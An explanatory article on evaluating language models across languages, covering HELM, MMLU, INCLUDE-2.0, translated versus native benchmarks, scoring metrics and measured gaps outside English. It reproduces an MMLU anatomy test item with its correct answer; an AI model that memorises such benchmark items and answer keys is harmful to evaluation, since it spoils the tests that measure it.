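# Holistic Evaluation of Language Models and Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in Benchmarks

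## How a language model is tested in more than one language

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates more text. The same model can answer exam questions, summarise news or sort customer complaints, and people use such models in many languages. Researchers use benchmarks to test how well a model does these things. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers.

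Holistic evaluation means testing models on many uses and by several measures, under the same conditions for every model, and stating what the tests leave out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gave the practice its name and ran 30 models through 42 kinds of test, all in English. This was normal, as most of the best-known benchmarks started out in English. But a good English score is weak evidence that a model can handle Swahili, or that it knows the rules a learner driver in Peru has to know. Tests in other languages need to check both whether the model can handle the language and whether it has the knowledge that speakers of the language need. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as a single exam question can show.

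### One question, from prompt to average

The question comes from the anatomy section of MMLU, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The test-taker has to name the body's ability to maintain its normal state, choosing from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer).

A model accepts only text, so researchers must turn the item into a prompt, which is text that invites an answer. Fitting a model to a task in this way is called adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues open the prompt with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, add up to five solved examples, then give the new question with its options lettered A to D, and end with the word "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the researchers take whichever of A, B,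 C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. The item scores 1 if that answer is D and 0 otherwise.

Several companies that sell access to their models do not reveal these probabilities, so newer benchmarks often need another rule. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) built *INCLUDE-2.0*, a benchmark in 91 languages that lets the model reason in writing and requires the final letter between two tags. At first they gave zero to any reply without well-formed tags, but after looking at the replies they also accepted a bare letter or a sentence stating which letter is the answer. Part of the score can therefore depend on whether the model follows formatting instructions, even when each question has four options and one right letter.

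A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. It is one example of a metric, a quantity computed from the answers. MMLU has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, so the anatomy question changes overall accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Random guessing yields 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9%, online workers without special training reached 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 90%. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing would achieve.

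### The same question in Spanish

One way to test the model in Spanish is to translate the item: *¿Cuál de los siguientes términos describe la capacidad del cuerpo para mantener su estado normal?* The options become *anabolismo*, *catabolismo*, *tolerancia* and *homeostasis*, and D is still correct. The translated item tests the same physiology plus the ability to read Spanish. If the translations are sound and a model does well on a few hundred items in English but badly on the same items in Spanish, the language accounts for the difference. One pair of answers would not show this, since a guess is right one time in four. A translated benchmark is a set of items written in one language, usually English, and translated into others. It is also a parallel benchmark, meaning that it has the same items in every language, so a Spanish score can be compared with a Korean one.

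Comparable questions can be harder in one language than in another. The four Spanish options look almost exactly like the English ones, so a model that knows very little Spanish could use its English to choose the right one. The Korean word for homeostasis, *hangsangseong*, does not resemble the English word and so gives no such help.

The alternative is to start from a question that somebody wrote in Spanish for Spanish speakers. A benchmark made of such locally sourced questions is called a native benchmark. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, is a native benchmark in 44 languages, built from 1,926 school, university, professional and driving exams. To test knowledge of the human body, an evaluator might take a question about homeostasis from a Mexican biology exam. It would require the same physiology as before, but the wording would be a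 Mexican teacher's rather than a translator's. Or the evaluator might take a pharmacy exam question on whether a particular antibiotic needs a prescription, where the answer depends on one country's law rather than on physiology.

Both are native items, but only the pharmacy question has local content. Published native benchmarks vary in the same way. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a comparison of tests in Nordic and Baltic languages, includes 1,614 questions from official Estonian school exams in seven subjects and 1,292 questions about people and events specific to Sweden. Neither set has translation faults, but low scores on the two would indicate quite different weaknesses.

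| Version of the item | What a correct answer takes | What a wrong answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| English original | English and physiology | Gap in the physiology |
| Spanish translation | Spanish and the same physiology | Weak Spanish or a faulty translation, if the model got the English right |
| Mexican exam question on physiology | Spanish as Mexicans write it, and physiology | Weak Spanish or a gap in the physiology, with no English twin to tell them apart |
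| Mexican exam question on prescriptions | Spanish and Mexican rules | Weak Spanish, ignorance of the rule, or the rule of another country |

When test items come from local sources instead of translation, they no longer match across languages. Romanou and colleagues warn users of INCLUDE-2.0 not to compare a model's knowledge between languages or countries, because each set draws on different exams, subjects and levels of difficulty. To recover some of the comparison, they translate every local item into English and give both versions to the same model. A model that succeeds only in English probably has the fact but struggles with the language, while one that fails in both probably lacks the fact. Success only in the original language is harder to interpret. The fact may be easier to retrieve in the language in which people mostly write about it, or the English translation may be poor, since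 another model (GPT-5.5) produced the translations without a full human check.

### Languages, varieties and cultures

Testing a model in "Spanish" requires choosing a variety of Spanish, which the label doesn't show. A language variety is a dialect or national form of a language, such as Mexican Spanish or African American English. A model can be good at one variety and noticeably worse at another.

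Languages also differ in how much digital text and data exist for training and testing models. High-resource languages have plenty, and low-resource languages have little. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. Fula, a West African language, has more than 65 million speakers but, as Liang and colleagues point out, few if any datasets. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, class Serbian as high-resource, Korean as mid-resource and Telugu as low-resource, although Telugu has several times as many speakers as Serbian. They admit that the grouping is rough. The distinction still matters because languages that lack training text tend to lack tests too, so models are likely to be weakest in the languages where evaluators have the fewest tests for detecting it.

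Singh and colleagues insist that a multilingual test need not be multicultural, since an item on American law is still about American law after translation into Telugu. Languages and cultures also don't correspond one to one. In INCLUDE-2.0, the Spanish items come from 20 countries, the Indian items are in 14 languages, and the Nigerian items are in 13.

The 2024 version of INCLUDE treated the language of a question as a clue to where the user lives. For example, a legal question in Greek probably comes from somebody under Greek law. This mostly works for Greek but not for Spanish, because "What is the voting age?" has no single answer across Spanish-speaking countries. The prompt in INCLUDE-2.0 therefore gives the country before the question, though real users may well leave it out.

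How much the place matters depends on the question, and Romanou and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- The answer is the same everywhere, as with homeostasis.
- The answer changes at the border, as with speed limits, voting ages and prescription rules.
- The answer is a fixed fact about a place that English reference works also record, such as a capital city or a major war.
- The answer is a fixed fact that circulates mainly in the local language, such as the name of a folk instrument or a cooking technique.

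A benchmark translated from English will have hardly any questions about folk instruments from outside the English-speaking world. Exams originally written in the local language cover much more of local life, including its mundane details. For example, *KMMLU* (2024), a benchmark of 35,030 questions from Korean exams, includes one on how large a solar power plant may be on a certain class of land if the builder holds only one kind of permit.

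### Comparing rankings

With scores in two languages, an evaluator will often want to know whether both tests put the models in the same order. Rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures this. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | English accuracy | English rank | Swahili accuracy | Swahili rank | Difference in rank (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 1 | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| X | 84% | 2 | 72% | 1 | 1 |
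| Y | 77% | 3 | 55% | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 61% | 4 | 40% | 4 | 0 |

The usual version, Spearman's, squares the differences in rank, adds them up, and scales the result by the number of models n:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here Σd² is 2 and n is 4, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1 and a complete reversal would give −1.

The correlation of 0.8 compares only the order of the models, so it misses drops in their scores. Every model in the table scores between 12 and 22 points lower in Swahili, and ρ would be the same if none of them did. The best model has also changed despite the high correlation, and which model is best is what a buyer most wants to know. Real results look similar. In INCLUDE-2.0, the median correlation between the ranking in a single language and the overall ranking is 0.95, but the overall leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came second or lower in 36 of the 91 languages.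 The gap was statistically significant in only eight of those 36.

Low correlations also need careful interpretation. For Oromo, an Ethiopian language, the correlation between the models' ranking and their overall ranking is only 0.007. But the best model scored 27% on the Oromo items, and guessing gives 25%. Nearly all the models were probably guessing, which would make their order mostly noise rather than evidence that some unexpected model is good at Oromo.

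### What a score is a score of

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task used to represent it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

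Suppose a researcher translates those word problems into Yoruba, the score drops, and the researcher reports that the model reasons worse in Yoruba. The model may have misread a word for "half" or "each" and done correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers, or found the right number and written it in a form the scoring rule rejects. The score supports the claim that the model solves fewer Yoruba word problems, but the claim about reasoning needs more evidence. Bean and colleagues recommend testing side skills separately, which here would mean checking plain reading in Yoruba and the answer format before attributing the drop to reasoning. In their review of 445 benchmarks, only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

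Rank correlation can provide part of the evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that an ability such as mathematical reasoning can't be measured directly, so researchers look for agreement among several tests of it (convergent validity) and weaker agreement with tests of other things (discriminant validity). If a Yoruba mathematics test ranks models exactly as a Yoruba reading test does, it quite possibly measures reading instead of mathematics.

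### From single datasets to multilingual collections

Researchers used to evaluate language systems on one dataset at a time, such as SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set from 2016. In 2018, GLUE combined nine English tasks into one overall score, and the top models passed the human level within a year. SuperGLUE, a harder successor, came out in 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues recount that models essentially matched people again about a year later. In response, MMLU tested subjects people have to study instead of linguistic skill. BIG-bench, in 2022, gathered more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors.

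XTREME, a multilingual benchmark released in 2020, covered nine tasks in 40 languages. It mainly measured cross-lingual transfer, a model's ability to use in one language what it learned in another. Developers trained a model on English examples of a task and then tested it on the same task in other languages. This design does little to test whether a model knows about the places where people speak those languages. Translated versions of MMLU later added questions on school and professional knowledge, most of it Western. Collections of exams originally written in each language, such as INCLUDE, then added questions about local knowledge.

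Benchmarks labeled "multilingual" are still less linguistically diverse than the label suggests. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 studies from 2021 to 2024, excluding English-only benchmarks. English was still the most common language, with Chinese, Spanish, French and German close to the top.

### The decisions, in order

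Anyone who builds or judges a multilingual evaluation faces roughly the same series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones.

1. Which scenarios to test, and by which metrics? A scenario is a use of the model, specified by task, kind of text and language.
2. Are English results enough for the purpose, or do they miss too much?
3. Which languages and varieties should the test include, given that nobody can include them all?
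4. Whose cultural knowledge should the items require?
5. Should the items be translations or new local questions, and how far can one stand in for the other (their proxy validity)?
6. In what language should the prompt be, and who or what grades the answers?
7. How should the scores from different tasks and languages combine, if at all?
8. What do the results justify saying about the languages and uses that nobody tested?

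## Choosing what to test and how to score it

An evaluator who tests only a few uses of a language model can miss large differences between models. In 2022, Liang and colleagues compared an Anthropic model with one from Microsoft and NVIDIA that was ten times its size. The two had very similar accuracy on most tests, but the larger model did better on questions they had to answer from memory. It scored 38.5% against 28.7% on questions that people had typed into Google, and 34.3% against 22.3% on WikiFact, a test of factual recall.

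Liang and colleagues checked whether either of two measurements could predict all the others, which would reduce the testing needed. The first, how well a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor guide to its accuracy on tasks when they compared models from different families. The second was model size. Larger models in the same family were reliably more accurate, but size did not predict accuracy well across all 30 models in any scenario.

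Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and the name HELM covers both the original tests and the software that runs them. HELM requires broad coverage with the gaps stated, several metrics for each scenario, and the same conditions for every model. Stating the gaps was the newest of these requirements. Earlier collections such as BIG-bench were sets of datasets, usually scored by accuracy, and nobody had first written down what an ideal collection would contain. Liang and colleagues listed the uses and qualities that could matter before choosing among them, so readers can see what is missing.

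### From conference tracks to 16 scenarios

One of Liang and colleagues' example scenarios is toxicity detection (deciding whether a text is abusive or hateful) in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models lists the standard tasks in each track of ACL 2022, a major conference on language technology, because there seemed to be no way to derive a complete list from first principles. For example, the summarisation track yielded summarisation and sentence compression, and the syntax track yielded parsing and part-of-speech tagging. The paper acknowledges that deciding which tasks counted as standard was partly subjective.

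Domains, or kinds of text, were harder to list, so "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" describes them by three properties: what the text is (news, fiction, social media), when it was written, and who wrote it or whom it is about. The paper leaves out where the text comes from, but notes that this may also matter, as it does for questions about voting ages.

Liang and colleagues made no list of languages. They tested even multilingual models such as BLOOM only in English, and they name the lack of other languages as a gap. They included several varieties of English, and the models consistently did worse on African American English.

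Then came the filtering. They dropped tasks that they could not expect an English text model to do, such as translation and describing images. Of the rest they kept those that users meet directly, which removed parsing and other steps that normally run inside a larger system. Five tasks survived, and they added a catch-all category for unusual kinds of text classification. Finally they picked datasets:

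| Task | Core scenarios | Kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Web searches, stories, conversations, science facts, exam questions and others |
| Information retrieval (ranking passages by relevance) | 2 | Web pages |
| Summarisation | 2 | News |
| Sentiment analysis (is a text positive or negative?) | 1 | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Comments on news sites |
| Miscellaneous classification | 1, made up of 11 small tasks | Bank customers' queries, terms of service, tweets and others |

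One objection to HELM is that its choice of tests depended on which datasets were available. It tests sentiment analysis only on film reviews because Liang and colleagues had engineering time for just one dataset, and this one came with altered reviews that they wanted for another metric. They found few or no datasets of text by elderly speakers. Existing datasets may also work poorly. HELM tests summarisation on two news datasets, but the automatic scores largely failed to reflect differences in quality that the researchers could see in the summaries, so the scores are a poor guide to which model summarises best.

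Liang and colleagues reply that their list makes such gaps visible, and they ask others to build the missing datasets. This defends their honesty well but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the list came from what researchers already study, as they also concede. Companies' customers were already using models for jobs that no conference track covered, and some uses are hard to imagine before the technology exists. An evaluator with records of what people ask a model could start from those instead.

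### Combinations that nobody tests

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) covers tasks, domains and language varieties independently, so each one on its list should appear in at least one scenario. Testing every task on every kind of text would be ideal, but it would take much more work. For example, six tasks, five kinds of text and four groups of writers make 120 combinations. Six well-chosen scenarios can include every task, kind of text and group at least once, but they leave the other 114 combinations untested.

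The drawback is that the tests can miss interactions, where a model does poorly on a task for a particular group of people even though its results for the task and the group look fine separately. Liang and colleagues give the example of detecting toxicity in text by marginalised groups. HELM has a toxicity test, and it has tweets in African American English, but the model only has to predict the text of the tweets and never has to judge whether real African American English is toxic. The closest test is a version of the toxicity test in which software replaces some words in the comments with African American English ones.

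HELM's results for OPT, a model from Meta, show how much an evaluation could miss by leaving out a combination. OPT had to classify comments as toxic or not, using a dataset that records which groups each comment mentions. The researchers also made small changes to the comments that should not affect the answer, such as typos, and scored the model by its worst result across the versions of each comment.

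| Comments that mention | Original text | With small changes |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 50.8% | 24.3% |
| Black people | 51.3% | 8.8% |

An evaluator who had filled in every cell except the last would probably have overestimated it. The original comments show no disadvantage for Black people, and the changes lower accuracy by 26.5 points on comments about White people. Subtracting the same 26.5 points from 51.3% gives a forecast of 24.8%, almost three times the real figure. OPT's accuracy was close to chance even on the original comments, so it was a poor moderator for everybody. Tasks and languages can interact in the same way: a model that summarises well in English and answers questions well in Tamil may still write bad summaries in Tamil.

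### Seven metrics

To choose metrics, Liang and colleagues went through the calls for papers of AI conferences and collected 32 qualities that researchers want in a system. They kept only those that an outsider can measure by sending text to a model and reading its output. This ruled out privacy, which requires knowing how the developer built the model, and trustworthiness, which depends on the social setting. Seven remained: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

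The definition of accuracy depends on the task. In classification it is the share of exact matches, and in free-text question answering it is the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Both are averages, so very bad results for a small group of people may hardly change them.

Calibration is about whether a model's probabilities can be taken at face value. If a model calls 1,000 sentences toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. To measure this, the researchers sort the answers by probability, divide them into ten equal bins, and compare the average probability in each bin (conf) with the share of correct answers (acc). The expected calibration error is the average gap:

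ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For example, a model's answers might fall into two bins of five. In the first, the model gives an average probability of 0.6 and gets three right, so the gap is 0. In the second, it gives an average of 0.9 and also gets three right, so the gap is 0.3. Averaging the gaps gives an error of 0.15. A company can accept a well-calibrated model's confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a person. Accuracy doesn't show whether this will work, because the more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

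Robustness is whether a model copes with small changes to the text, such as misspellings and odd capital letters. If s(i, v) is the score on version v of item i, then:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σ_i min_v s(i, v)

The researchers take the model's worst score on each item and average those scores. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, the large Microsoft and NVIDIA model was the third most accurate, with 72.6%. Its robust accuracy was 38.9%, so accuracy alone would have made it look like a safer choice for this task than it was.

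The worst-case rule is harsh, however, because a model that gets each of five versions right 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. So a user who makes typos would probably see an accuracy between 38.9% and 72.6%. Liang and colleagues also wanted to test changes that should alter the answer, to catch models that ignore the important words, but they had suitable altered items for only two datasets.

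HELM measures fairness by testing whether accuracy depends on who is speaking or whom the text mentions. It uses the same worst-case rule, but changes the dialect or swaps words that signal race or gender. Where a dataset records people's groups, HELM also compares accuracy between the groups directly. The researchers chose word swaps because they work on almost any dataset, but swapping words in one group's text can't capture every way another group's text differs.

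Bias has nothing to do with right answers. It measures whether the text a model writes mentions some groups more than others, or links them to stereotyped jobs. In a worked example, the model's output contains five male words and two female ones. The score is half the total distance from equal shares:

½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214

A score of 0 means equal mention. Equal mention isn't always the right target, and the formula allows others.

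Toxicity is the share of a model's outputs that an automatic detector, Perspective API, flags as toxic. The detector makes mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' illustration, it flags the words "son of an immigrant grocer" in one of three sentence endings. Efficiency covers the time and computing power a model needs. The researchers found no strong trade-off between efficiency and accuracy across all 30 models, though within each family the more accurate models were larger and less efficient to run.

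### Why the metrics belong together

Before HELM, researchers usually tested for accuracy on one dataset and for toxicity on another built for that purpose. A company that wants a model to answer questions about films would then learn how accurately the model answers questions and how it responds to offensive prompts, but not whether its answers about films are offensive. Liang and colleagues found that toxicity differs between these settings, with little toxic output in their core scenarios and far more when they gave the models toxic prompts.

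Measuring bias alongside accuracy can also reveal problems that accuracy scores alone don't show. HELM includes BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, some of which don't give enough information to determine the answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy, 89.5%, and the next two models had 48.4% and 44.9%. When the information was missing, only these three models leaned towards common social prejudices.

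Sixteen core scenarios and seven metrics make 112 pairs, and HELM measured 98 of them, or 87.5%. The 14 gaps follow a pattern:

- Eight are bias and toxicity on the four multiple-choice datasets, where the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic.
- Six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation datasets. It is hard to say how a good summary should change when the article does, so Liang and colleagues doubted that robustness and fairness scores would mean much there.

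BBQ is one of 26 additional scenarios outside this grid. They test seven topics in more depth: language, knowledge, reasoning, copying of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. Together with the core scenarios, they make up HELM's full set of 42.

### Standard conditions and what they cost

Before HELM, a model had published results on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's model had no test dataset in common, and some companies' models had no public results. HELM raised the average to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests. HELM gave every model the same instructions and number of solved examples.

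Without such a rule, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. The problem persisted in 2025, when Stanford CRFM collected published results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found four accuracies for one model, Qwen2.5 72B: 51.4%, 55.3%, 58.1% and 71.6%. The developer reported the 58.1%, and the other three came from leaderboards (public rankings of models), including HELM's at 55.3%. Each leaderboard had its own rules, so standard conditions make scores comparable only within one evaluation.

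The same conditions also don't suit every model equally, because a prompt format that works well for one can greatly lower another's scores. Liang and colleagues warn that a model that does poorly in HELM may do well in other settings. They also didn't know which models had seen the test items in training.

The 2022 evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The researchers paid companies $38,001 in fees and used about 19,500 graphics processor hours to run other models themselves. At those rates, repeating everything in each of the 91 languages of INCLUDE-2.0 would cost about $3.5 million and take about 1.8 million processor hours, if the datasets existed.

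One way to save money is to ask fewer questions. In 2025 Stanford CRFM added adaptive testing to HELM, which works rather like an exam that gets harder or easier depending on the answers so far. It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which each language model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%. An answer gives the most information about the model's ability when the chance is near 50%, so the software updates its estimate of that ability after each answer and picks a next question of about the same difficulty. CRFM estimated difficulties for more than 78,000 questions in 22 datasets from the answers of 183 models. For another model, Llama 3.1 8B, 200 questions chosen this way from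 a toxicity dataset gave a much better estimate of ability than 200 chosen at random.

Adaptive testing helps less with neglected languages, because it estimates each question's difficulty from earlier models' answers, and a new benchmark in Oromo has no such answers. It also shortens each test, but each new language still needs its own.

### How HELM has changed

CRFM also saved money by removing parts of the benchmark. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original "quite heavyweight". They removed calibration because many newer models no longer provide probabilities, and passage ranking because it was very expensive. They also removed the robustness and fairness tests because the results had correlated well with accuracy. They added tests of medicine, law and translation from five languages into English, so the main leaderboard now included some text in other languages,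 but only for translation into English.

The correlation is a good reason to drop robustness if the aim is to rank models, but a much weaker one if the aim is to find out where a particular model fails. The correlation held even though one of the models in the data fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA.

HELM Capabilities, which Stanford CRFM released in March 2025, went further. It tested 22 models on five scenarios, with one score for each:

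| Capability | Scenario | Leading model in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Reasoning | GPQA, graduate-level questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Following instructions | IFEval | Palmyra-X-004 |
| Dialogue | WildBench | DeepSeek v3 |
| Mathematics | Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | Not named |

CRFM preferred recent scenarios that the best models were not yet close to solving. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first overall, mostly because of its mathematics results, but it led only one of the five scenarios, so testing several tasks was still worthwhile.

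But HELM Capabilities stopped using several metrics in each scenario. Safety had its own leaderboard by then, so readers again found a model's accuracy in one place and its safety in another, an arrangement that Liang and colleagues had objected to in 2022. According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software still includes metrics for bias, toxicity and efficiency, so evaluators can add them to their own tests.

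More specialised leaderboards followed, one for long texts in September 2025 and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) in December. The long-text leaderboard ranked models almost as HELM Capabilities had, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it also revealed a weakness in every model that the general ranking had not shown. On a test that asks the model to find and repeat a particular reply from a very long conversation, which Stanford CRFM describes as computationally simple, the best score was only 0.256 out of 1.

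HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers look after the code, and the leaderboards stay online without new evaluations. Some tests may break as companies retire models or change their APIs, according to the policy. HELM's results are therefore becoming dated, and anyone who wants to compare current models on its scenarios has to run the tests themselves.

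### Whether any benchmark can be general

Raji, Bender and colleagues made a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the year before HELM appeared. They argued that no benchmark can measure general ability, because people build every dataset for particular purposes and choose what to include. Their main examples were GLUE and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Combining datasets makes a larger collection, but its contents still depend on those purposes and choices. On this view, a high score is evidence about the tasks in the collection, and calling it a measure of general language understanding claims too much.

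Liang and colleagues accepted most of this in HELM's original design. They state that nobody can test every scenario, devote a chapter to what is missing, and publish results for each scenario, down to the individual prompts and answers. They can justify testing broadly without making claims about general ability, because different tests find different weaknesses, as the long-text result shows.

The objection is stronger against the later versions. In HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues set out to measure "general capabilities" with nine datasets, though they caution against reading too much into the rankings. HELM Capabilities uses a single dataset for each ability, so its score for "reasoning" is accuracy on 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in English. Being bad at working out who inherits what under a will, or at reasoning in Hausa, would not lower a model's reasoning score.

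## How much an English-only test misses

About 19% of the world's people speak English. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) start from this World Bank figure in *τ-Multilingual*, a benchmark for voice agents (programs that complete tasks for callers through spoken conversation). Testing only in English gives no direct evidence of how well a model will serve the other 81%. English results may still be enough if scores carry over well to other languages.

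In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted the number of people who speak each language against the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all the addresses, around two and a half times its share of speakers. Languages of low- and middle-income countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, have far fewer addresses than their number of speakers would suggest. Models learn largely from web text, so there is some reason to expect them to be weaker in these languages.

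But this is a prediction, and no models were tested. The count of web addresses is only a rough guide to how much useful text exists, because an address can lead to a whole book or to a login page. It is also an imperfect guide to results. In Ray and colleagues' tests, voice agents did almost as well in Hindi as in English, but much worse in Korean.

Choosing which languages to test by looking at current users would undercount the people with the most to gain. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a World Bank atlas chapter, that in May 2025 people in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often, per internet user, as people in low-income countries. Poor language support is only one of the causes they give, along with expensive data packages and a lack of digital skills. Still, a model that works badly in a language will have few users in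 it, so an evaluator who relies on usage records would see no need to test that language.

### Gaps on matched questions

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, shows why comparing languages requires the same test items in each one. One model scored more than 20 points lower in Tamil than in English, and another scored 30 points lower in Marathi. The paper does not attribute these gaps to language, because the Tamil and Marathi conversations involved different agents and tasks. Those conversations might have been harder.

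Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, avoided this by giving models the same items in 17 languages. They took ten tasks, including science questions, programming problems and instructions with checkable conditions (such as "use fewer than eight sentences"), and translated most of the material by machine. Three native speakers then corrected each item in almost every task. Llama 3.1 70B completed 69.7% of one set of programming exercises with the corrected text but 47.8% with raw Google Translate output, so bad translation alone can look like a large gap in a model's ability between languages.

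Huang and colleagues summarise each model's gap on a task as follows:

GAP = Σ max(s(en) − s(l), 0) / (n − 1)

Here s(l) is the score in language l, the sum runs over every language except English, and n is the number of languages including English. Suppose a model scores 80 in English, 78 in French, 60 in Telugu and 83 in Korean. Subtracting each of the other scores from the English score gives 2, 20 and −3. The formula counts the negative difference as 0, so the gap is 22/3, or about 7.3 points. A better score in Korean therefore can't offset a worse one in Telugu, which seems right, since it doesn't help Telugu speakers. But the average doesn't show that nearly all of the gap comes from Telugu, so an evaluator needs the separate scores too.

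On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored above 50% in English and French but below 40% in Telugu. Guessing would yield 25%, so the model's advantage over chance was much smaller in Telugu. In one exception to the usual pattern, Qwen2.5 did better on the science questions in Korean than in English. Huang and colleagues suspect that its training data included a lot of Korean science.

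Larger models did better on average, but in most model families the larger model had the smaller gap on only slightly more than half of the tasks. In Google's Gemma2 family, the version with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) had smaller gaps on most tasks than the version with 27 billion. Yet the smaller version completed 53.9% of the programming exercises, averaged over all languages, while the larger one completed 66.7%. Telugu speakers would generally care more about the score in Telugu than about its distance from the English score, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose a model that is worse in both languages.

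The models in BenchMAX are old, and most of its tasks need only a single reply. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents, which have to take a series of actions. Each agent uses apps such as email and a calendar on a simulated phone to carry out a user's request, and passes if its actions match the required ones. The researchers translated the requests and the phone's contents from English into ten languages, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed.

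All seven models did worse outside English. The average drop ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen model, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1. Gemini was still the weakest of the three leading commercial models, both in English and in the other languages. In a smaller experiment, the gap persisted when the models ran at maximum reasoning effort.

Caciolai and colleagues attribute only 55% of the drop to real failures by the agents, with 35% due to defects in the translations and 10% to errors in the automatic grading. If the same proportions hold for each model, Gemini's real gap is about 5 points and the small Qwen model's is about 10. A company whose agent sends emails and moves appointments would still notice gaps of that size.

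### Voice agents

Speech makes the gaps larger, at least in some languages. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), of the software company ServiceNow, built *EVA-Bench* to test voice agents on business calls, at first in English. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) presented the multilingual version, which the company published in December 2026. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written summary in French, gives the main results for six agents on 213 scenarios in nine languages, with the same tasks and business rules in each language. The agents' accuracy on the first attempt was 17 points lower on average than in English.

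The best system in English was not the best in Japanese. Cartesia's agent succeeded in 86% of the English scenarios but only 32% of the Japanese ones, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Live led in Japanese with 50%. Cartesia's agent succeeded in all nine languages on only 7% of scenarios, and no system did so on more than 12%. This last measure is strict, since a system with an independent 75% chance of success in each language would succeed in all nine only 7.5% of the time.

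Ray and colleagues ran 4,500 simulated calls in six languages with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Native speakers helped to adapt the callers' names, voices and manner of speaking, while the tasks stayed the same. The results are broadly consistent with ServiceNow's, in that European languages did fairly well and Korean did badly:

| Source | Task | Small drops from English | Large drops from English |
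|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Science questions in writing (DeepSeek-V3) | French, also above 50% | Telugu, more than 10 points |
| Ray and colleagues | Customer service by voice | Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, at most 3.2 points | Korean, 14.7 points; Mandarin, 8.4 points |
| Le Fil IA | Business calls by voice | German, 6 points | Japanese, 35 points; Korean, 26 points |

The drops in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were too small to distinguish from chance. In those languages, agents now complete customer service tasks like these almost as often as they do in English. They still do clearly worse in Korean, Japanese and Mandarin, although plenty of text exists in Japanese and Mandarin.

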